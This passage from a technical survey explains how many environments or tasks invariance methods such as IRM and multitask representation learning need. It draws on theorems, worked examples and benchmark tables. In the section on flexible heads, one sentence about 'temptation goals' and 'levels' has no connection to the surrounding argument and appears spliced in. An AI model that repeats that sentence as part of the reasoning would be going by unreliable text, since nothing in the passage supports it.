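| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The means of colour and background each change between the first two environments, but their sum doesn't. A representation that keeps only the sum therefore has the same best classifier in both, but fails in a new environment where the means are −2 and −1. The third environment rules out this representation because the sum changes there. If the third environment's means had been 1.5 and 1.5, the sum would have stayed the same. The theorem excludes degenerate cases of this kind.

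In general, the best weight on a feature of this kind is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. A combination of spurious features passes if this ratio is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and the combination has one unknown weight per spurious dimension. With 100 dimensions, 100 environments still leave a solution, but 101 almost never do. With 50 environments, a predictor can retain 51 independent spurious combinations and still pass.

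Any such predictor uses more information than the best invariant one, so it has lower training error and IRM selects it instead. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that some predictors satisfy IRM's invariance constraint using only spurious features. These predictors have lower error than the best invariant predictor in every environment where the spurious combination is informative enough.

### Comparing means and covariances

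This threshold is a property of IRM, and other methods can need fewer environments. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) use the same model but look directly for what changes between environments.

Their first method averages all the inputs with label 1 in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every average, so the averages differ only because of spurious features. 101 environments give 100 independent differences, which cover all 100 spurious dimensions. The learner keeps the combinations of input coordinates whose average is the same in every environment and trains an ordinary classifier on them. IRM needs the same number of environments, but this calculation is simple and always finds the best solution, whereas IRM can get stuck at a worse one.

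If there are more than two classes, each class's average provides separate differences. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about $100/k + 1$ environments are enough for $k$ classes, or 11 for ten classes. Predicting a number instead of a class still takes 101 environments.

The second method of Wang and colleagues uses covariances, which measure how the inputs vary together. Among inputs with label 1, the covariance matrix is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part. In the model, all spurious features have the same variance within an environment, so the spurious part is a fixed matrix multiplied by that variance. Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's cancels the invariant part and reveals all 100 spurious dimensions at once, so two environments are enough if their spurious variances differ. If the variances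 are nearly equal, sampling errors can hide the difference, so a more robust version combines several pairs of environments.

Simulations with five spurious dimensions confirmed both counts. The method based on means matched an ideal invariant predictor with more than five environments. The method based on covariances did so with two, as long as the variances differed.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the last layer of networks trained on real data. One task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the kind of bird. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 62.9%. It rose to 76.1% with the method based on means and 82.5% with the one based on covariances. For a network already trained to do well on its worst combination, replacing the layer changed this accuracy by less than one percentage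 point. The backgrounds served as the environments, so a designer would need to know the spurious feature in advance.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, drop the assumption that spurious features share a variance. The covariance of the spurious features can be almost anything, as long as it includes a random component that is independent in each environment. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and works in rounds:

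1. In the first group, find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, are the same in every environment.
2. Discard everything else.
3. Repeat with the remaining features and a new group, until only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features.

The invariant features always survive, because their covariances match in every environment. A set of $k$ spurious combinations survives only if its entire $k \times k$ covariance matrix matches across environments, which is very unlikely for large $k$ when the covariances are partly random. With high probability, each round therefore removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. Each round needs a new group of environments, because the algorithm selected the surviving combinations based on their covariances matching in the old group.

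Seven rounds are enough for 100 spurious dimensions, and doubling the number of dimensions adds only about one round. The theorem doesn't give an exact number of environments because it specifies the size of the groups only up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues also prove that IRM can still accept a spurious predictor despite the random covariances. With 100 environments, IRM accepts a purely spurious combination of features if it lies on all of 100 curved surfaces in a 100-dimensional space. These surfaces all pass through the origin, and such surfaces normally meet in an even number of points. There must therefore be another meeting point, which corresponds to a spurious predictor that IRM accepts. For ordinary training, they show that with 100 or fewer environments, any linear classifier above a certain training accuracy can be wrong at least half the time once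 the spurious means are reversed.

In simulations with 3 invariant dimensions, 32 spurious dimensions and 3 to 15 environments, iterative matching was the most accurate method given the same number of environments. Chen and colleagues note that another algorithm needs only a constant number of environments under their assumptions, but they consider it too brittle to use when those assumptions don't hold.

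### When the learner sees each feature separately

In the example with colour and background, two environments are not enough because the learner can keep the sum of the two features and discard the rest. Suppose instead that the learner can only keep or drop each feature, and must use the best weights for those it keeps. The best weights for colour and background are 4 and 2 in the first environment, and 2 and 4 in the second. Keeping both therefore fails the test, as does keeping either one alone, so two environments are now enough to exclude both features.

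Fan and colleagues prove that a general condition is enough to exclude spurious variables in linear regression. They call a variable spurious if, on average over the environments, it correlates with the part of the outcome that the true predictor leaves unexplained. The condition is that for every set of variables that includes a spurious one, the best linear predictor using that set differs between at least two environments. This doesn't require more environments when there are more variables, so two environments can be enough to exclude 100 spurious variables.

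The method minimizes the average error plus a penalty, which is positive if any variable the predictor uses correlates with the predictor's errors in any environment. The true predictor has no penalty. A predictor that uses a spurious variable could avoid the penalty only if its weights were optimal in every environment, and the condition rules this out. If the penalty is large enough, the true predictor is therefore the unique solution. The error from limited data shrinks at the best possible rate for linear regression. A single environment isn't enough, because for any predictor that uses a variable outside the true set, some distribution consistent with the model makes that predictor exactly right.

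Two different environments don't always meet the condition. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example with one cause and one effect of an outcome. The outcome has a variance of 1, half of which comes from the cause and half from noise. The effect equals $s$ times the outcome plus noise with a variance of 1, where $s$ is 1/2 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The best weight for predicting the outcome from the effect is

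$$\frac{s}{s^2+1},$$

which is 0.4 in both environments. The mean squared error is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, for an average of 0.5. Predicting from the cause also gives an average of 0.5, so neither the weights nor the average error show which variable is spurious.

Invariant causal prediction would reject the effect here because it compares the full distribution of errors. A third environment with $s=1$ would also expose it, because the best weight there is 0.5. Such coincidences should be rare. Gu and colleagues say the condition holds with probability 1 in causal models if the interventions vary without special structure.

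### Why the counts differ

The table compares the requirements for 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions.

| Source | What the method compares | Main assumption | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | The best predictor for a representation of rank 10 | Linear general position | 112 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | The best classifier for a representation | Normal distributions with varied spurious means | 101 |
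| Wang and colleagues | Class means | Varied spurious means | 101 |
| Wang and Balasubramaniam | Class means for ten classes | Varied spurious means in every class | 11 |
| Chen and colleagues | Class covariances, in rounds | Partly random spurious covariances | Grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions |
| Wang and colleagues | Class covariances | One shared spurious variance, different in two environments | 2 |
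| Fan and colleagues | The best weights for each set of variables | Separately measured variables that meet the condition above | 2 |

The methods that need the fewest environments use more of the information in each one. A class mean for 110 inputs has 110 numbers, and comparing it across two environments reveals only one spurious direction. A covariance matrix has 6,105 different numbers and can reveal many directions at once.

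They also depend on stronger assumptions. The methods that compare means or covariances assume that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, given the label. Suppose one source of digits contains many more sevens than another. The distribution of shapes given the label then differs between the sources, even though the relation between shape and label is the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a method that matches distributions could then discard shape, while IRM could still keep it. All the counts except the one from Fan and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, and all of them are for linear models. With nonlinear representations, IRM can still rely on a spurious feature even after training on many environments.

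### The cost of the search

Excluding 100 spurious variables with two environments can take a lot of computation. With 110 variables, there are about $10^{33}$ possible sets to check. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any set gives a useful invariant predictor is NP-hard for two environments. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of variables.

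The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. For each formula, it constructs covariances for two environments so that each solution of the formula corresponds to one invariant set of variables. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Finding invariant sets remains hard even when the condition of Fan and colleagues holds, and when every wrong set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments. More data doesn't make it easier, because the proof already assumes exact knowledge of the covariances.

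The methods of Wang and colleagues avoid this search because their model is much more restrictive. Gu and colleagues propose a compromise for separately measured variables, which penalizes each variable according to how much predictions that use it vary between environments. A setting controls how much computation goes into estimating this variation. With a modest amount of computation, the method still finds the true predictor if the relations among the variables have a simple enough structure.

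Another setting controls the strength of the penalty, so a designer can reduce the influence of spurious features without eliminating it. This can be useful because ignoring a spurious feature lowers accuracy wherever the feature is still reliable. In the two training environments with coloured digits, ignoring colour reduces the best possible accuracy from 85% to 75%.

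## Why a spurious feature can survive an invariance test

The results on how many environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs apply to its exact definition. The penalty researchers use in practice is a weaker check, because it tests only whether rescaling a predictor's output would reduce the error in some environment. A predictor can pass this check and still rely on a spurious feature such as colour.

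### A predictor that passes everywhere

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two inputs, shape and colour. Each is 1 or −1, like the label. In the paper's main example, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

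Any two environments in which colour differs in reliability are provably enough to identify every predictor that meets the exact definition of invariance. There are only two such predictors. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 0.8 times the shape, which is the average label for that shape. The second has the lower error, so exact IRM selects it.

The weaker check lets other predictors through. Suppose a predictor outputs $w_1$ times the shape plus $w_2$ times the colour. Let $a$ be the average product of shape and label, which is 0.8 here, and $b$ the average product of colour and label, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Rescaling the output can't reduce the squared error if

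$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2ab = w_1a + w_2b.$$

This must hold for both values of $b$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. If $w_2$ isn't zero, then

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

For $a = 0.8$, one solution gives shape a weight of 0.625 and colour a weight of 0.33. Neither weight depends on $b$, so this predictor passes the check however reliable colour is, and adding more environments of this kind cannot exclude it. It also has a lower training error than shape alone if colour matches the label more than about 71% of the time on average, so the practical version of IRM selects it.

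Ordinary training gives colour a weight of 0.25, so the penalty makes the predictor rely on colour more. In a test environment where colour matches the label 10% of the time, the loss (half the mean squared error) is 0.18 for shape alone, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for practical IRM. All three classify equally well because shape always determines which label they predict, so relying on colour harms only the confidence of the predictions.

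The extra solutions exist only if $a^2$ is above 1/2, meaning shape matches the label more than 85.4% or less than 14.6% of the time. In the original coloured digits, shape matches the label 75% of the time, and the practical version finds the right predictor. A designer can also avoid the problem by adding an environment with random colours. Colour then matches the label 68% of the time on average, and shape alone has the lowest error of the predictors that pass the invariance test.

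IRM failed less severely with neural networks. On the original digits, Kamath and colleagues found that it had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. On their own example, the two methods did about equally well, although the network with the best training objective did about as badly as one that always outputs 0. Kamath and colleagues also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings of their IRM network, which gave it an advantage over ordinary training.

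### Invariant in training but not elsewhere

Even the exact definition can lead to a poor choice. Another example from Kamath and colleagues has two clues, each sometimes absent. Either clue alone has the same relation to the label in every environment, but their combined relation changes, so IRM can use only one. If the second clue is present more often in the training environments, IRM selects it. In some other environments that clue is almost always absent, and the predictor does hardly better than guessing, whereas the first clue would have worked equally well in every environment.

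A spurious feature may also survive because its reliability changes only after training. Suppose the environments differ in one parameter, which ranges from 0 to 1. Varying it below 1/4 alters only the reliability of colour, and varying it above 1/4 alters only the reliability of shape. Even infinitely many training environments with values below 1/4 would support relying on shape.

Kamath and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the probabilities are analytic functions of the setting, meaning that their values over any small range determine them everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that meets the exact definition. Their proof for the practical version needs infinitely many environments.

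### Recognizing the training environments

A network that learns nonlinear features can treat familiar inputs differently from unfamiliar ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on nearly all the training data and uses them on almost all other inputs.

Suppose there are 100 spurious features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. Almost every data point is about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ away from the mean for its environment and label. By the theorem's bound, fewer than ten training points in a million fall outside balls of radius 14 around these means. For points inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. For points outside, it uses all the features, with the weights that ordinary training would give them.

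The penalty for this predictor is almost zero, because it shrinks with the square of the share of points outside the balls. Its training error can be slightly lower than that of the best invariant predictor, since the spurious features improve its predictions on those few points. IRM may therefore select it. With limited data, the two predictors may agree on every training point.

The predictor fails in a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means and their mirror images. If the balls have a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$ for $d$ spurious features, the theorem requires this distance to be at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d}$. A larger margin $\delta$ means fewer test points fall into a ball.

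This condition is stricter than necessary in the example. At a distance of 20, the edge of the nearest ball is six standard deviations from the test mean, so with ten training environments, fewer than one test point in ten million falls into any ball. A distance of 20 isn't extreme, since two means are typically 14 apart if the means of different environments vary as much as the points within one environment.

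In such a test environment, the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the relation between the spurious features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time. This part of the theorem assumes that the weights from ordinary training worked reasonably well in each training environment. An exact mirror image of a training environment would not cause the failure, because its points would fall inside the balls.

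The theorem shows that this predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, which lets the features effectively memorize them. Their own two-bit example doesn't depend on this, because the same four inputs occur in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues agree that training environments covering the whole range of spurious features would guarantee good results, but they expect ordinary training to do just as well in that case.

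### How much data the test needs

With limited data, even an invariant feature looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues consider three environments where shape matches the label 75% of the time. They shift the frequencies for shape and colour by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. Only the predictor that always outputs 0 now passes the practical check exactly. A moderate penalty gives nearly the same result as before, but beyond a certain strength the solution jumps to 0.

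Ahuja and colleagues therefore allow a small penalty, and prove how many examples are enough for linear predictors. They assume a finite list of $N$ candidates that includes the right one, and training environments that differ enough in every direction. With probability $1-\delta$, IRM gets within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the invariant predictor after

$$\frac{16L^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

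examples, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes when the output is rescaled. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The bound for ordinary training has a similar form, but there more data only brings the learner closer to a predictor that uses the spurious feature.

The experiments used four versions of the coloured digits, which differ in how colour becomes related to the label. The table gives the test error in percent. In all but the first, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a predictor that uses only shape has an error of at least 25%.

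| What colour depends on | Ordinary, 5,000 examples | IRM, 5,000 examples | Ordinary, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which images the designer selects | 23.9 | 28.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| The label | 75.2 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Whether the label is wrong | 67.9 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| A mixture of the last two | 62.9 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

With 5,000 examples, IRM had no clear advantage over ordinary training in any version. With 60,000, it did far better in the three versions with wrong labels and about as well in the first. Ahuja and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using only data from the training environments, so these gains don't come from tuning it on the test environment.

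IRM's advantage over ordinary training can disappear with more data. In a test with ten input variables and a hidden common cause, Ahuja and colleagues measured the squared distance between the learned weights and the correct ones. With 50 examples, it was 1.48 for ordinary training and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000, it was 0.07 for both, because the hidden cause biased ordinary training only slightly.

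### What the hardness results assume

Gu and colleagues prove that finding the invariant variables is NP-hard by translating 3SAT formulas into covariances for two environments. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. There are seven ways to satisfy a clause, so the construction uses seven input variables per clause, plus one extra.

In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated, and the best predictor gives a weight of 1 to every variable it uses. In the second, the covariances are set so that these weights remain the best only if the predictor uses the extra variable and one variable per clause, and these choices don't contradict each other. A useful invariant predictor therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

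The result is slightly weaker for data that identify the invariant predictor, because the proof then uses a randomized translation. A fast algorithm would therefore solve every problem in NP with high probability rather than with certainty.

Finding an approximate answer is also computationally hard. With $d$ variables, an algorithm that always got within a relative squared error of $1/(20d)$ could solve 3SAT, because rounding its weights to 0 or 1 would give the exact solution. A more elaborate construction extends this to errors as large as $1/d^c$ for any fixed $c > 0$. Checking only small sets of variables doesn't help either, because the results may give no information about larger sets.

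These results assume only that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. They don't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis would have implied that the search takes time exponential in the number of variables, because the construction needs only seven variables per clause. A much faster search is now conceivable, but it can't take polynomial time unless P equals NP.

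All of this concerns the worst case. Gu and colleagues show that if the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, a learner can test each variable separately and keep those whose individual weight never changes. For 110 variables, that means 110 tests instead of about $10^{33}$. It isn't enough for the variables to be uncorrelated in only one of two environments, because the hard cases already have that property.

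### Benchmarks and shortcuts in text

Early benchmarks gave little reason to prefer invariance methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a collection of image tasks with data from several sources. Kamath and colleagues report that ordinary training with current networks and data augmentation achieved state-of-the-art results on these tasks.

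Ahuja and colleagues suggest two explanations. People labelled many of the images by looking at them, so the relation between image and label may hardly change between sources, in which case ordinary training does as well as IRM. The sources may also overlap too little for a comparison, as with photographs and sketches of birds. When the sources do overlap, Ahuja and colleagues propose training an ordinary model on each one. Strong disagreement between the models would suggest that they use spurious features and that IRM could help. Ahuja and colleagues did not test these suggestions on the benchmark.

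Results for text were similar. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRM had no consistent advantage on the WILDS benchmark. In a 2021 study of natural language inference, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres, and more when the researchers made them differ in a known bias.

Their November 2026 study built environments of this second kind. They created shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in three ways: from the label, from a hidden common cause, and by selecting which texts to include. Each shortcut varied in strength between two training environments, and its relation to the label reversed in the test. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate.

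They also tested less artificial shortcuts, such as the association between gender and profession in real biographies, and an actor's name inserted into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually marking positive reviews and Adam Sandler negative ones. The table includes one of the nine combinations for comparison.

| Shortcut | How often it matched the label in the two training environments | Ordinary accuracy when it reversed | IRM accuracy when it reversed |
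|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words in book reviews | 70% and 90% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Gender in biographies, average of ten pairs of professions | 99% and 80% | 43.4% | 78.8% |
| Actor's name in film reviews | 100% and 85% | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM reduced the influence of all three shortcuts but did not always remove it. Accuracy in distinguishing attorneys from paralegals rose from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance. For the actors' names, the strong penalty that produced the figure in the table also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty slightly raised overall test accuracy but left the predictor more sensitive to misleading names.

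Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only labels for which environment each text came from, so the shortcut doesn't have to be identified. But Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcuts when they built the environments. When a shortcut was equally strong in both environments, IRM did no better than ordinary training, although even a small difference in strength was often enough for IRM to help.

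They trained only one linear layer on top of a language model whose other weights stayed fixed. This made the comparison between the two methods fair, but it gave the network little capacity to learn to recognize its training environments the way Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor does. They did not test whether IRM would remove the same shortcuts if the whole network were trained.

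## Task diversity and shared representations

The invariance methods in the last two sections compare environments to find features that a learner should discard. Researchers also find features worth keeping by training one network on many different tasks. The tasks share most of the network, called the *representation* $h$, and each task has its own small part, called a *head* $f$. For a new task, researchers keep the representation and train only a new head. This works if the training tasks have determined every part of the representation that the new task needs.

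### Three features and a plane

Suppose a network predicts how much different mice like different foods, and each mouse is one task. The network receives 100 chemical measurements of a food. Only fat, salt and sugar matter, and each of these three features is a weighted sum of the measurements. A head is a list of three weights, one for each feature. A mouse with the head (1, 0, 0) likes only fat, and one with the head (1, 2, 0) likes salt twice as much as fat. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

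If every mouse in training ignores sugar, all the heads have a 0 in third place, so they lie in a plane. A representation that computes fat, salt and bitterness then predicts every training preference perfectly, because no head uses the third feature. Suppose a new mouse likes only sugar, so its head is $(0, 0, c)$. If fat, salt and bitterness are all uncorrelated with sugar, no head on the learned features does better than predicting the average, and the mean squared error is $c^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. More data from the new mouse won't reduce this error as long as the representation stays fixed, and neither will adding more training mice that ignore sugar.

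The heads must therefore span all three dimensions, which takes at least three tasks, or $r$ tasks for $r$ dimensions. It also matters how well they span them. In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) measure this for $t$ tasks by listing the heads as the rows of a matrix $A$ and taking $\nu$, the smallest eigenvalue of $A^\top A/t$.

In this example, a short calculation shows why $\nu$ matters. For any learned representation, the extra error on a task with head $\alpha$ is $\alpha^\top M\alpha$, where the matrix $M$ depends only on the representation. The average over the training tasks is the trace of $MA^\top A/t$, which is at least $\nu$ times the trace of $M$. The trace of $M$ is in turn at least as large as the error on any head of length 1. For every such new task,

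$$\text{extra error on the new task} \le \frac{\text{average extra error in training}}{\nu}.$$

Suppose the average extra error in training is 0.001.

| Heads of the three training mice | $\nu$ | Largest possible extra error on a new mouse |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.0017 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 (sugar missed entirely) |

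The second set of mice spans all three dimensions, but only one mouse likes sugar, and only slightly. Even for an ideal set, $\nu$ can't exceed $1/r$ if all the heads have length 1, because the eigenvalues then add up to 1. With 100 features, the error on a new task could still be 100 times the average in training.

### The general condition and its bound

Tripuraneni and colleagues extend this to heads and representations of any form. They call a set of training tasks $(\nu, \epsilon)$-diverse if every representation $h'$ that the learner might choose satisfies

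$$\text{worst extra error on a new task} \le \frac{\text{average extra error in training}}{\nu} + \epsilon,$$

where each task uses the best head for $h'$. The representation with bitterness has no extra error in training but a large one on the mouse that likes sugar. When all the training mice ignore sugar, the condition therefore fails for every $\nu$, unless $\epsilon$ is as large as that error.

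If the condition holds with a negligible $\epsilon$, and the learner has $n$ samples from each of $t$ training tasks and $m$ from the new one, its extra error on the new task is at most of the order of

$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)+t\,C(\mathcal F)}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}}.$$

$C(\mathcal H)$ measures the complexity of the possible representations, and is roughly the number of adjustable parameters in simple cases. The tasks share one representation, so all $nt$ training samples help the learner find it. $C(\mathcal F)$ measures the complexity of a head. The learner must fit a separate head for each training task and another for the new task, which has only $m$ samples.

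For example, suppose $C(\mathcal H) = 10{,}000$, $C(\mathcal F) = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, with 100 training tasks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term falls to 0.1 with 1,000 samples from the new task, whereas a learner without the training tasks would need about a million. But reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 110 million training samples, and halving $\nu$ would quadruple that number. Sharing a representation is therefore worthwhile when data from old tasks are easy to collect or when many new tasks will use the representation.

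Tripuraneni and colleagues contrast their bound with an earlier one whose first term shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, so more data from each task doesn't reduce it. Their bound improves with both more tasks and more data per task, but it assumes that the tasks are diverse. It also assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in every task, that the true representation is among those the learner considers, and that training finds the best fit to the data.

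For linear representations with $k$ features of $d$ inputs, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, prove a faster rate,

$$\frac{dk}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_2},$$

with $n_1$ samples from each of $T$ training tasks and $n_2$ from the new one. Halving this error takes twice as much data, whereas halving the general bound takes four times as much.

Later work needs weaker assumptions. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) still requires linear heads, but it allows the inputs to have different distributions in different tasks and successive samples to depend on each other, as they do when a robot records its own movements. This matters for agents, because an agent's policy affects which states it sees. The paper also requires less data per task. Earlier theorems for linear representations required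 a number of samples from every task proportional to the number of input variables, however many tasks there were. With 1,000 input variables, 10 features and 1,000 tasks, that is on the order of 1,000 samples per task, while the new requirement is on the order of 20.

### More flexible heads can need far more tasks

Flexible heads make it harder to determine the representation, because a head can compensate for the representation's errors or ignore them. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) shows how quickly the number of tasks needed can grow.

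Their example uses heads that consist of a single artificial neuron. It outputs zero unless the features point in nearly the same direction as its weights:

$$f(z) = \max\{0,\; w\cdot z - (1-\epsilon/2)\},$$

where neither $w$ nor the list of features $z$ is longer than 1. With $\epsilon = 1/2$, the neuron responds only to features within about 41 degrees of $w$. In three dimensions, these directions cover an eighth of a sphere. In ten dimensions they cover about 0.4%, and in twenty about 0.005%.

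If no training head responds in some direction, a representation can replace all features pointing in that direction with zeros and still have no training error. But a new task with a head in that direction is then impossible to learn. Covering every direction takes at least eight tasks in three dimensions, about 250 in ten and more than 20,000 in twenty. Xu and Tewari prove that the number of tasks must grow exponentially with the dimension. The temptation goals were similarly hard to rule out because each level could expose only one wrong goal.

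For other heads, Xu and Tewari give a lower bound in terms of the *eluder dimension*. This is usually the length of the longest list of inputs in which a function's value at each input remains uncertain even when its values at all earlier inputs are known. They use a slightly modified version that swaps the roles of inputs and functions, so it measures how many tasks it takes before performance on them determines performance on every other task. Until the number of training tasks $t$ reaches this dimension, some new task can have an error at least $t/2$ times the training average. For linear heads, the dimension is roughly the number of features.

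Nonlinearity alone doesn't cause the exponential growth. If every head is approximately a weighted sum of 20 fixed functions, 20 suitable tasks are enough. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) bounds a related quantity, the task-eluder dimension, for heads that pass a weighted sum through a fixed curve. The bound requires the extra error to grow steadily as the learned weights move away from the true ones. Xu and Tewari's neurons don't meet this condition because their output stays at zero over most directions.

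Making only the new task's head more flexible does much less harm. If the training heads are linear and the tasks diverse, the representation also works for a new task whose head is a multilayer network. The first layer of such a head computes weighted sums of the features, and the training tasks have ensured that the representation supports those. The later layers can magnify the remaining error, but only by a limited factor. Xu and Tewari conclude that simpler tasks generalize better.

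In the simulations, the training task had several outputs, each of which can be treated as a separate task. With the total data held constant, more outputs led to lower errors on a new task. When the training heads were nonlinear, pretraining had no significant benefit, and heads with two or three layers seemed to do some harm.

### Choosing training tasks for a particular target

A designer who cares about only one new task doesn't need the training tasks to cover every direction. In *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2022), the learner writes the new task's head as a weighted sum of the training heads, with the smallest possible weights. It then draws more samples from tasks with larger weights.

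Suppose 99 training mice ignore sugar, while the hundredth and the new mouse like only sugar. Only the hundredth mouse then gets any weight. Equal sampling draws just 1% of its data from that mouse, so by the paper's bounds it needs about 100 times as much data in total as sampling that mouse alone. The learner usually doesn't know the weights in advance, so it estimates them in rounds and keeps drawing some samples from tasks that seem irrelevant. For linear representations, Chen and colleagues prove that this method never does worse than equal sampling, up to the factors their bounds omit, and comes close to what it could achieve if it knew the weights. It also did substantially better than equal sampling in tests on corrupted images of digits.

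The resulting representation may be poor for other tasks. A learner that drew nearly all its data from the hundredth mouse would learn little about fat and salt.

### Reinforcement learning with many tasks

When an agent collects its own data, varied tasks can also help it find rewards. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a long hallway where an agent can step forwards or backwards. The agent explores by occasionally replacing its preferred action with a random one.

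If the only reward is 40 steps away and an episode lasts 40 steps, an agent that moves at random reaches it about once in a trillion episodes. Now add 39 tasks with rewards at distances of 1 to 39 steps. An agent that has solved the task at distance 39 can use the same policy in the last task, and needs only one lucky step at the end. Let the probability of a random action at step $h$ be $1/(h+1)$. The chance of making no random move in the first 39 steps is

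$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{39}{40}=\frac1{40}.$$

The agent then moves at random with probability 1/41, and half of these moves go forwards, so it reaches the reward on average at least once in every 3,280 attempts. If it first picks one of its 40 policies at random, as in Xu and colleagues' algorithm, this becomes once in about 131,000 attempts. The same argument applies to each step from one task to the next.

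They call a set of tasks diverse if, whenever the agent is still clearly suboptimal at one of them, exploring with all its current policies leads to a substantial improvement in at least one task. The number of episodes needed is then polynomial in the size of the problem. When rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, $d$ tasks per time step are enough, each rewarding a single feature at that step. These tasks again cover every dimension, but the theorem also requires that the agent can reach each feature often enough.

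A test with a simulated walking robot suggests that moderately difficult tasks can provide more variety than extreme ones. Xu and colleagues trained the robot on obstacles in one of three height ranges and counted how many of 121 courses it mastered. The average was 28 with low obstacles, 42 with medium ones and 12 with high ones. The robot's movements also varied more across the features its network had learned when it trained on medium heights.

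Once an agent is collecting rewards in every task, sharing a representation can reduce the cost of learning. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*, study $M$ tasks whose values are linear in $k$ shared but unknown features. They first consider *contextual bandits*, where each action brings an immediate reward and doesn't affect later situations. If the features are linear in $d$ inputs, the total regret per task after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

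$$\sqrt{dkT}+d\sqrt{\frac{kT}{M}}.$$

They also prove that agents that learn each task separately can have regret of order $d\sqrt T$ per task, under a condition on how hard it is to distinguish the best policy from others. With 1,000 inputs, 10 features and 1,000 tasks, sharing a representation reduces this by a factor of five, ignoring constants. With only ten tasks, the bound shows no benefit. Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with several steps and representations that can be nonlinear.

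The regret bound for a new task requires the task's head to be a weighted sum of the training heads, and its situations to be similar enough to those in training. Even then, errors in the representation add a fixed amount to the bound at every step, and only more training on the original tasks reduces that amount. In tests on small mazes with different starting points and lava squares, representations learned from five or ten mazes helped the agent learn new ones. When the representation came from a single maze, the agent's regret showed no clear sign of levelling off, perhaps because one maze had not taught it all the features needed for the new ones.

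The same approach works for agents that imitate an expert. Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, bound the agent's loss of return by

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}+2\zeta},$$

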